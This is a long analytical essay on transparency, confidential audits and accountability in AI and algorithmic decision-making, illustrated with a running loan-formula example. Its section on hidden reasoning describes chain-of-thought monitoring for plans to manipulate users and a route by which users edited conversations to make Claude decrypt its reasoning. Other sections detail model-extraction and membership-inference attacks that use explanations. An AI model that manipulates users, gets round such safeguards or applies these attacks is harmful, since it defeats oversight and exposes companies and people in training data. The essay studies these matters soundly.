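*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that MLCommons says has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. The questions AVERI used covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore.

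An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024 used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The trial tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both projects.

Trask and colleagues do not report how Gemini scored, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about the model's safety. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, so in this case the evaluator saw more than aggregate results.

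The pilot protected Google's secrets better than it protected AVERI's. An enclave's guarantees assume that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude against the users, but Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's engineers also judged it too much work to replace all the proprietary parts of Gemini's code, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or confirm that all of it followed the allowlist. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

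Engineers could fix the problems specific to the pilot, but others come with the technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that users of secure hardware have to trust the company that designed and made it. Ordinary software flaws can also defeat the protection. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, concludes that enclaves "aren't a silver bullet". The firm had examined an enclave system that WhatsApp built for AI features and found several flaws that undermined users' privacy. Meta then fixed them.

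Double-blind evaluation also covers only a small part of an audit. It can keep test questions secret, but it can't show how a company decides to release a model or whether the company has another model the auditor doesn't know about. The enclave's signature on its software doesn't by itself prove that the company uploaded the same model its customers use.

### When the audited company pays

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient. This problem has become urgent because leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

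Brundage and colleagues share this concern. They say that an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings, that auditors should disclose their financial ties, and that people who move between AI companies and auditors should wait before working on related audits. They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. In other industries, a common warning threshold is 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees coming from a single client. With so few frontier developers, it would be hard to stay below that. An auditor with six clients who all paid the same would get about 17% of its fees from each.

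Someone other than the audited company could pay the auditor. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if an auditor misses a risk they cover. A regulator could also pay auditors from a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues require payment by a third party at AAL-3, but do not recommend a particular funding arrangement because there is little evidence on which works best.

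None of these options would fully solve the problem, because auditors also depend on the company for access. Even an evaluator that charges nothing may soften its criticism if the company can refuse to show it the next model. A levy would help with the money, but auditors would also need a right to access that the company can't withdraw in response to a bad report.

People also question auditors' independence for reasons other than money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. An auditor with those ties might be too harsh, just as one who wants repeat business might be too lenient. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation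 will lead to meaningful oversight.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules for auditors could help its business. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body like the one for accountants, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The accounting board's inspection reports suggest that such a body would catch some poor audits but not prevent them all.

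### When the public cannot check the conclusion

With confidential audits, people have to trust an auditor instead of a company. If the auditor confirms the lender's 97%, the refused applicant still can't see the loan files. She has to trust that the auditor looked at the right ones and counted correctly.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The company would publish a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair. The public would learn what the auditor examined, at which assurance level, and what it concluded. An arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove before publication. METR has already done something similar for Anthropic. It read an unredacted version of a safety document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

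Auditors would also document their work in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat it. The applicant would then have better evidence than the lender's word, but weaker evidence than a test like *Gender Shades*, which researchers could repeat without the companies' permission.

Cryptography may eventually let the public check some claims directly. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The lender could publish a fingerprint of its secret formula, then prove to each applicant that the same formula produced her score. In a related project, Anthropic has promised a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that people can trace them to a particular set of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation to be practical for large AI systems. They can also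 prove only precisely stated claims. The applicant could confirm that the lender used the same formula for everyone, but not that the formula should deduct three points for a store card.

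## The case for withholding information

Confidential audits are justified only if companies have good reasons to withhold some information from the public. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, list three: a model has competitive value, people may game it once they know how it works, and it may leak sensitive information about its training data. Language model developers have used related arguments to justify hiding the text their models write while working towards an answer.

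The strength of these reasons depends on what the company would disclose. A lender runs almost none of these risks by publishing its error rate, but it may run all of them if it publishes its model's weights or explains every decision in detail.

### Copying a model through its explanations

The lender fitted its weights to its own old loan files, including loans that customers never repaid. A rival that learned the weights would benefit from those losses without having suffered them, and lenders would have less reason to pay for developing a good formula. This is the usual argument for treating a model as a trade secret.

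A rival that can see exact scores needs three invented applicants to work out the three weights, but with some kinds of explanation it would need only one. A common way to explain a decision is to report the model's gradient, which is how much the output changes when each input rises by one unit. The loan formula's gradient is (0.5, 2, −3) for every applicant. If the lender sent the refused applicant this gradient as an explanation, she would have the whole formula except the bar of 20.

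Milli and colleagues proved that gradients also quickly reveal some more complicated models. They studied a neural network with one hidden layer of h units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the network's d inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs.

As long as no unit switches on or off, this network behaves like the loan formula and its gradient stays the same. When a unit does switch, the gradient jumps by that unit's input weights multiplied by its weight in the final sum. The attacker therefore picks a random line through the space of possible inputs and finds each jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The difference between the gradients on either side of a jump gives the unit's weights, except for their sign, which the attacker works out from ordinary outputs.

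This method takes on the order of h log h queries, while an attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d × h. With d = 784 inputs and h = 100 units, and ignoring constants, the method needs hundreds of queries instead of about 78,000. Gradients require fewer queries because each one contains d numbers, while an output is a single number. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights.

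Milli and colleagues also copied image classifiers by training new models to match the originals' gradients as well as their outputs. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two larger networks that classify small colour photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered versions of an image, which produces a cleaner explanation, gave almost no protection against copying.

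Counterfactual explanations, like gradients, help people copy a model. They tell a person what change would have led to a different decision, such as closing one store card. Each one gives a copier a point on the boundary between refusal and approval, and three well-chosen points would determine the whole boundary for the loan formula. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with the original model in about 93% of cases. In another, Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees exactly.

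Other attacks need many more queries. Miura and colleagues needed 2.5 million queries with gradients to copy an image classifier to 81% accuracy without any of its training images. Reaching the same accuracy without gradients took eight times as many. But even 2.5 million is far more than an ordinary customer sends, so the company might well notice. Withholding all explanations does not fully protect a model, because attackers can sometimes construct their own from its predictions.

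The lender could also give vaguer explanations, such as telling the applicant that her store cards had counted against her, but not by how much. A rival would learn very little from that. Trade secrecy is a reason to withhold the weights and anything that reveals them, but it is a poor reason to withhold the refusal rate for each age group, because a rival couldn't use those rates to rebuild the formula.

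### Gaming a published rule

Suppose the refused applicant finds out about the penalty for store cards. She closes one of her three cards, her score rises from 17 to 20, and the lender approves her loan. A week later she reopens the card. She is as likely to default as she was when the lender refused her. If enough applicants do the same, the number of cards on an application will no longer help the lender predict who will repay.

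*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better. If the school chose pupils by the number of books in their homes, parents could fill their attics with books nobody reads. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change their own features at a cost. Contestant gets 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worthwhile if it costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision is right for Contestant's original features, so its best rule allows for how people will respond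 to it.

For example, the lender might expect everyone to close up to two store cards before applying, which can add as many as 6 points to a score, and respond by raising the bar from 20 to 26. Someone whose honest score is 17 can then reach only 23, so gaming doesn't help her. But a man who earns 40 thousand, has no payment record and has never had a store card scores 20. He would have got the loan under the old rule, but now he can't because he has no cards to close.

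A rule designed to account for gaming can still work better than one that ignores it. Hardt and colleagues tested theirs on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. The method is efficient when the cost of a change is simple to describe, such as the price of the extra books. For arbitrary costs, even finding a rule that comes close to the best one is computationally intractable.

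Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. But they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good decisions. The lender could reasonably keep its use of store cards secret if it can't find a better predictor, because the cards are easy to close and reopen.

Applicants can also improve their scores by becoming safer borrowers. If the refused applicant pays every bill on time for another two years, she gains 4 points and scores 21. That requires managing her money well, which is what the lender wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish this kind of effort from gaming and ask when a published rule can encourage it.

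In one example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Students can study, which improves both marks, or they can cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 1 point to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to only one. If the test counts for the whole grade, cheating raises the grade more. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 1 point to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 0.75, so students do better by studying.

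If an hour of cheating adds 2.5 points, a student who spends half an hour cheating on each piece of work gains 1.25 points on both, which beats an hour of studying however the teacher weights the two. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, no reasonable rule can stop people from switching their effort from what the evaluator wants to something else if the switch gets them better marks. When no such switch is possible, a simple weighted sum is enough to encourage the right effort.

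The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to withhold some factors but not others. If the lender keeps the whole formula secret, it gives up the chance to reward people for paying on time. Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that secrecy favours insiders. A loan officer's cousin may hear about the store cards when other applicants don't.

### When secrecy makes decisions less accurate

People can still guess at a rule that is kept secret. If the lender secretly raises its bar to 26 because it expects applicants to close two cards, it will refuse a reliable borrower who honestly scores 20 and hasn't heard that cards matter. Secrecy also makes it harder for the lender to predict what applicants will do.

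Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error when people have to guess the rule − error when they know it

Even good guesses about a rule can have serious consequences. People who try to meet a rule usually do no more than they have to, so they end up close to the line between refusal and approval. A small mistake about where that line lies can then leave many of them on the wrong side.

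Ghalme and colleagues measured how much keeping a lending rule secret increases its error, using more than 20,000 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper and a rule built with Hardt and colleagues' method. They simulated applicants who had seen how the rule treated other people and changed their own features accordingly. The error was about 9 percentage points higher when applicants had seen only a few decisions than when they knew the rule, and still about 4 points higher when each had seen 4,096 decisions. With fully informed applicants, the rule was about as accurate as an ordinary model on applicants who changed nothing, so the lender lost almost no accuracy by publishing it.

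When people had seen few decisions, the secret rule also wrongly refused roughly half of the low-risk applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule. One simulated applicant would have got a loan on her true details, but she changed them because nearly everyone she knew had been refused, and the lender then refused her too. People with few connections are at a disadvantage because they have fewer decisions to learn from.

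Ghalme and colleagues also found that secrecy reduced the error in some cases. They compare disclosing a rule with hiding it, but the rule was designed for people who know it. A lender that could predict its applicants' guesses could design a better one. In the Prosper experiment, "low-risk" meant that the platform had scored an applicant as low-risk, not that the applicant had repaid. Secrecy probably works best when few people try to guess the rule, which is unlikely to last for something as important as a loan.

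### What explanations reveal about people

An explanation can also expose people other than its recipient. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to find out whether it was used to train a model. Membership alone can be sensitive, because if a lender trained a model only on customers who had defaulted, anyone who showed that a neighbour's record was in the training data would learn that the neighbour had defaulted.

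*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) investigates whether explanations make such attacks possible. Training tends to make a model confident about the examples it learns from, so small changes to those examples barely affect its output. The numbers in their gradients are therefore close to zero, and so to one another. An example outside the training data is more likely to lie near the boundary between two answers, where small changes matter more and the numbers vary more widely. The attacker calculates the variance of the numbers and guesses that the person was in the training data if the variance is below a threshold.

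The loan formula is immune to this attack because its gradient is the same for everyone, but more complex models can be vulnerable. Shokri and colleagues gave the attacker sets of records, half of them from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack did better than guessing on shopping records with 600 features and on Texas hospital records with 6,170. It did no better than guessing on census records or diabetic patients' records, which had far fewer features, and it was ineffective on images.

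The difference seems to depend partly on how much a model memorises. The Texas model was correct on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, while the census model was correct on 85% of both.

Explanations also helped attackers less than these results might suggest. An attacker who combined them with other signals, such as the model's confidence in each possible answer, did no better than with the strongest signal alone. A company that already publishes those confidence levels may reveal little more by also publishing gradients. The extra risk is greater for a lender that otherwise tells applicants only yes or no.

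Some explanations reveal training records directly. A lender could justify a refusal by showing the applicant the records of past customers that most influenced the decision. Shokri and colleagues attacked explanations of this type and could reconstruct almost the entire dataset when the records had many features. Members of minority groups were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model.

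Later attacks have had some success with other explanations, according to Oksuz and colleagues. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how far a person's details were from those in a counterfactual explanation. On one set of home-loan data, this let them identify about 5% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several of their other tests, the attack performed close to random guessing.

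An explanation can also reveal private details about the person it concerns. Suppose the refused applicant's letter shows that her income added 20 points, her payment record added 6 and her store cards subtracted 9. Someone who finds the letter and knows the weights can divide each number by its weight to find that she earns 40 thousand, has gone three years without a missed payment and has three cards. Luo and colleagues reconstructed people's details from similar breakdowns on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They didn't need to know the weights in advance, because they could submit their own records to learn how the explanations worked.

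The lender can reduce this last risk without withholding the explanation from the applicant, by protecting the letter as carefully as the application. Technical defences can reduce the other risks. Oksuz and colleagues cite tests by Benhmida and colleagues in which changes to the explanations cut leakage about membership by 46.5% to 95%, while making the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. But they conclude that no defence works everywhere and no type of explanation is always unsafe. Privacy is therefore a strong reason not to show applicants other customers' records, but a weaker reason not to tell them which factors mattered.

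### Why users see only a summary of the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it chose to show users a model-written summary of this chain of thought instead of the raw text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons: monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage.

OpenAI wanted to check the chain of thought for warning signs, such as plans to manipulate the user. For this to work, the model has to write freely, so OpenAI could not train it to follow content policies or please users in that text. But without such training, the chain of thought might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see. If companies published the raw text, they would be under pressure to train away embarrassing passages, including some that would have been useful warnings.

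This is probably the best safety argument for hiding the reasoning, although it assumes, as OpenAI acknowledged, that the chain of thought is faithful to how the model reached its answer. It also supports hiding the text only from the public, because outside evaluators could read it under a confidentiality agreement without creating the same pressure.

OpenAI admitted that hiding the raw chain of thought had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answers. It has since made an exception for gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can work with the raw text from those models, and says that the models OpenAI hosts will not offer it "for the time being". Developers can request a summary from the hosted models instead. People who run gpt-oss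 can also see text that OpenAI did not train to be presentable, so commercial reasons may explain much of the difference in how OpenAI treats the two groups of models.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic switched to summaries and told developers who needed the full text to contact its sales team, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. By late 2026, no setting returned the raw text, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. A different model writes the summary, and the newest models return it only if the developer asks. These models may refuse if a developer tries to get them to include their reasoning in the answer.

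Google similarly shows developers only the final answer by default and lets them turn on summaries of the reasoning, according to *Gemini thinking*, a guide that covers the Gemini 3 series. Both Google and Anthropic charge for all the reasoning a model writes, not just the summary.

### Training rivals on a model's output

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their models on o1's reasoning. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. The reasoning is valuable to a copier because it contains far more information than the answer alone. A model trained on a worked solution can imitate each step instead of having to work out the steps from the final answer.

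Anthropic now gives distillation as the main reason for its new restrictions on how developers handle its models' reasoning. The models return their reasoning in encrypted form, and developers send it back with the next message so the model can continue where it stopped. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some users found they could edit earlier parts of a conversation to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic's system now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools haven't changed since the model wrote the reasoning. If they have, the system returns an error, unless the developer has agreed to let it delete the reasoning.

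The rule applies to every developer account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For four other recent models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. It also says that a model trained this way can acquire Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

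That is a stronger argument than lost sales, because the harm would fall on the public. But companies disagree about how far to restrict distillation. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter in which 235 companies, including Amazon and NVIDIA, defended distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. OpenAI signed later. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

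A company can oppose mass copying without hiding the reasoning from everyone. For instance, it could give the raw text to developers whose identity it has checked. Anthropic's old arrangement with its sales team could have worked this way. This would be harder to manage than a general ban, and one dishonest customer could still leak a lot of text.

### What developers say they lose

Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for developers who build products on these models to find mistakes. Suppose the lender uses a language model to read bank statements and enter each applicant's income. The model enters 30 thousand for someone who earns 40 thousand, which lowers her score by 5 points. The raw reasoning might show that the model overlooked the payments from her second job. From a summary, the developer might learn only that the model had added up her salary payments, and would then have to find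 the mistake by trial and error.

Willison, a developer who needs to interpret what a model does, was "not at all happy" with OpenAI's decision in 2024. The companies also recognise that reasoning is useful for this. Google advises developers to read the summaries to understand failures, and Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. But the key ideas may not be enough for debugging, because the fault can be in a detail.

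Sometimes developers don't get a summary either. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that summaries they had requested were missing. A reply said this was known to happen under certain conditions, particularly when the model had access to tools, and that organisations had to verify with OpenAI to receive summaries at all. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer found that "concise" summaries kept coming back empty.

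Anthropic's restrictions also affect developers who have no interest in copying Claude. Many shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a conversation. Anthropic accepts these uses as legitimate and offers other ways to do them, but some developers have to rewrite their software. If they let the system delete the affected reasoning instead, the model continues without it and may write considerably more text, which the developers pay for.

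## The case that disclosure alone does not hold anyone to account

Even if the lender published everything, including every loan officer's notes, nobody would have to justify the refused applicant's score to her. Several critics accept this kind of openness but deny that it holds anyone to account, and some add that it can do damage.

### Trust depends on what people can check

By 2002, British schools, hospitals and universities had faced two decades of growing demands to record and publish their performance, yet people told pollsters that they trusted public institutions less. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) doubted that more disclosure would help.

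O'Neill points out that people need trust only where they have no guarantee. An auditor can check the lender and a regulator can check the auditor, but the checking has to stop somewhere, and then people have to trust someone. The aim should therefore be to place trust well. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who cheated investors out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. His investors needed a way to judge whether he was honest, competent and reliable, and more trust would not have helped them.

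Publishing information doesn't necessarily help people place their trust well. According to O'Neill, they can do so when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it in some way. If a lender tells a refused applicant that having three store cards lowered her score by 9 points, she can count her cards. If it instead publishes a 200-page report on its testing methods, she has far more information but can check almost none of it, so she would have to trust whoever explained the report to her.

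Disclosure can also make statements less honest. People who know the public will read their words may "massage the truth", as O'Neill puts it, and head teachers may write references so bland that an employer learns nothing from them. A loan officer who expects to see her notes online will probably write "did not meet criteria" instead of "I doubted that his second job would last", so an auditor who reads them later will learn less. OpenAI made a similar argument for hiding its models' raw reasoning from the public.

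O'Neill's evidence that disclosure has damaged trust is thin. Reported trust fell while disclosure grew, but much else changed in Britain over those years, and O'Neill is wary of the polls. She notes that people who say they don't trust hospital consultants still want operations and get cross when they are delayed. In 2017 she said polls showed little recent change in trust. Her point about checking is stronger because it doesn't depend on any trend.

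As an alternative, O'Neill proposes "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain themselves to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it independently. This is close to the case for confidential audits, but she doesn't reject publication. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2022) takes her to mean that trust and transparency are deeply in tension. O'Neill is milder in her later chapter, *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, where she calls transparency an effective antidote to secrecy but says it requires too little for effective communication. For example, a lender can meet a duty to publish even if no reader understands what it publishes.

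### Seeing a system without the power to change it

The lender can keep using its formula after a newspaper publishes it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal, the first being that it can be disconnected from power. Exposure often works through shame, so it needs a target that is vulnerable to shame. The paper's counterexample is the data broker industry, which trades in personal information. Calls for transparency have had little effect on the industry, partly because people often can't trace data to its original source once brokers have traded it. If bad conduct continues after exposure, the public may become more cynical.

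Disclosure also leaves the work of oversight to individuals. Suppose all four lenders in town publish their formulas and test results. To benefit, the refused applicant has to find, understand and compare the documents, although the lenders may not have measured the same things. Ananny and Crawford argue that this assumes a market in which everyone has perfect information, chooses rationally and fully consents, which they call "a persistent fiction". Even if she reads everything, she has no better lender to choose if all four penalise store cards.

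A company can also hide information by releasing too much of it. Ananny and Crawford describe an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing them all, leaving someone to search hundreds of reams of paper for the incriminating page. Even people who can see everything may not understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system and still couldn't say exactly where the fault was.

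Ananny and Crawford therefore want people to look across a system as well as inside it. The loan formula could be public and reasonable even if the credit bureau still counted a store card the applicant had closed and loan officers approved the resulting refusals without reading them. Anyone who studied only the formula would miss both problems.

The article relies on theory and examples, so it can show how disclosure fails but not how often. Sometimes publicity is enough. After the *Gender Shades* audit, IBM and Microsoft improved their face classifiers without a regulator's order. Both had customers who might care about the results, but data brokers may not have such customers.

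### Audits that become rituals

Professional auditors could do this work for applicants, but they can follow every required step and still find out very little. Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* describes how auditing spread from finance to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment. Outsiders often find it hard to judge the quality of specialised work, so they check whether the organisation has procedures for controlling it. The organisation can then pass by keeping good records of those procedures.

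For example, an auditor might certify the lender after confirming that it has a written policy on age discrimination, that a manager signs a quarterly review of it and that all staff have attended the training. If nobody has compared refusal rates across age groups, the audit can't show whether the lender discriminates, but customers may well assume the certificate means it doesn't.

Goodhart's law applies to audits too. O'Neill gives the example of schools ranked on exam results, which have a reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers, even if its syllabus is worse.

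Writing in The Independent in the 1990s, Power said that very demanding audits are often needed because weak outside oversight leads to fraud and waste. But he objected that Britain had stretched a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. A refused applicant might once have asked the branch manager to look at her case again. The audit has left her worse off if the lender now answers complaints by pointing to its certificate.

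### Which audits led to consequences

Some audits force changes, but few of those reviewed in *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) led to concrete results such as product recalls, redesigns or new rules. The review covered 341 academic papers published between 2018 and 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. The researchers looked for any change that followed an audit, from news coverage to fines.

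Academic studies concentrated on measurement and rarely included demands for specific changes. Among those that tested products, models or algorithms, 32.5% mentioned some form of "bias" in the abstract but only 14% mentioned "accountability". Audits outside universities more often had visible effects.

| Who acted | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists at The Markup and ProPublica | Facebook's advertising tools | A US Justice Department settlement made Facebook stop using a special audience tool for housing ads |
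| Foxglove, a non-profit legal group | An algorithm that graded British school-leavers | The exam regulator abandoned the grades |
| American Civil Liberties Union | An Idaho algorithm that cut support for people with developmental disabilities | A court stopped the cuts |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | TikTok's use of children's data | A fine of £12.7 million |
| ORCAA, a consultancy hired by HireVue | HireVue's tests for job applicants | HireVue announced changes only after a campaign group complained to a US regulator |

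HireVue had commissioned its own audit and decided what it would cover. Critics said the audit was too general to support any particular allegation or demand, and that HireVue misrepresented its findings. After the complaint, the company said it would stop analysing applicants' faces. Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that give an impression of accountability without the substance. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes from this research that auditors have to decide why they are assessing a system and what they want to achieve, as well as how to measure it.

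Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits have more effect when they name a target, make specific demands and reach people who can act on them. These factors mattered more than whether the auditor worked for the company. Auditors with a contract can see more and start earlier, but managers may ignore or censor them. Auditors without one can publish what they like, but companies may retaliate or dismiss their work.

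Birhane and colleagues rate journalists' audits as the most effective, but their evidence is weak. They chose two of the most prominent newsrooms, so less successful investigations by other journalists are missing. Journalists also publicise their results, whereas a law firm's advice is usually confidential and might have changed a product without anyone else knowing. Academic audits can take years to have an effect, and *Gender Shades* was itself an academic audit. The five individual cases are more convincing. In four of them, a court, regulator or government department was involved in what happened next. In the fifth, Foxglove had previously threatened or brought legal action against public bodies.

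### What sanctions need

These criticisms show that disclosure is not sufficient for accountability. Accountability still requires information, because courts, regulators and others can't punish bad conduct they don't know about. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* describes a chain in which observing a system gives people insight, and the resulting knowledge is a precondition for holding the system accountable. Any step in this chain can fail to lead to the next.

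The audits that led to consequences support this reply. The Markup collected data from volunteers and from websites. The American Civil Liberties Union uses public records requests, and the Information Commissioner's Office examines documents and interviews staff. All of them needed evidence, but much of it came from somewhere other than what the companies chose to publish.

Suppose the lender's officers keep overruling good scores for applicants over 60. If the lender publishes its refusal rates in a town with no regulator, it can carry on even if the newspaper complains. A regulator that can fine lenders but has no information about their decisions has no grounds for a fine. A regulator that can demand the loan files could fine the lender even if the lender had never published anything. Holding the lender to account therefore requires information about its decisions, but that information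 doesn't have to be public.

The regulator doesn't always need information from inside the system either. It could prove age discrimination from the applications and decisions alone, without knowing that the system deducts three points for a store card. Ananny and Crawford make a similar point when they call looking inside systems "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient". The evidence the regulator needs depends on what it has to prove. It would need the officers' notes to prove deliberate discrimination, but perhaps not to order the lender to reconsider the refusals.

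The information also has to reach someone who can use it. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. For a refused applicant, that audience might be a consumer group, which can spot a pattern in thousands of refusals and challenge it in court more easily than one applicant could.

*Transparency*, a review of research on open government, finds that transparency may contribute to accountability under certain conditions. It identifies three ways the two might be related: transparency might help outsiders question a public body, help the body's superiors question it, or make people behave well enough that accountability is less necessary. The third could explain why some companies fix faults before anyone threatens them with a penalty, as IBM did with its face classifier.

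Public information is still useful when a regulator can demand private files, because the regulator has to know which files to ask for. Published refusal rates could alert a journalist to the lender's treatment of older applicants, and the resulting story could prompt the regulator to investigate. If there is no regulator, the story might persuade lawmakers to create one. Birhane and colleagues credit journalists' audits with inspiring both new legislation and regulatory action.

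Publication also lets people check on the regulator. If the regulator reads the lender's files, finds the discrimination and does nothing, older applicants can find out only if the refusal rates are public.

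## The case that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

Published refusal rates could show that the lender turns down older applicants more often, but they wouldn't explain why the refused applicant scored 17. Some philosophers think the lender owes her that explanation even if auditors have approved the formula.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* begins with Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without being told the charge. He can't show that he is innocent, and he had no chance to obey a rule he didn't know about. Vredenburgh sees a similar problem in Washington, D.C., which introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

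Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their case to decision-makers and plan around the rules. If the refused applicant learns that each store card lowers her score by 3 points, she can check how many cards the lender counted and ask it to correct any mistake. She can also plan, by closing a card or waiting until her payment record improves. If she thinks store cards shouldn't count at all, she can object to the rule, but she would also need to know why the lender uses it.

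Vredenburgh argues that an interest creates a right only if it is weighty and under threat, nothing else would protect it as well, and protecting it isn't too burdensome. The argument covers only powerful institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and, where people need credit to get on in life, lenders. It doesn't give people a right to an explanation of a music app's recommendations.

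One objection is that people only need evidence of unfair treatment, which an audit could supply more cheaply. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people don't have a lawyer in the family, and they might not realise that a "red" score was evidence of unfair treatment unless the employer had to say what the test measured and why that mattered for the job.

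### General rules and someone to ask

An explanation can be expensive to produce and still fail, either because it is so simple that it leaves out what mattered or because it is so complete that it is too hard to follow. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would require an institution to collect more data about people and document its decisions in great detail.

Vredenburgh's solution is to give people a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free experts to help them use it. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments that assumed people earned their annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned 1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people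 could correct their debts without an individual explanation.

This worked because people knew when they had earned their money. The refused applicant might know the whole loan formula and still not know that the credit bureau's file counts a card she has closed. She needs to see both the formula and the information about her that the lender used.

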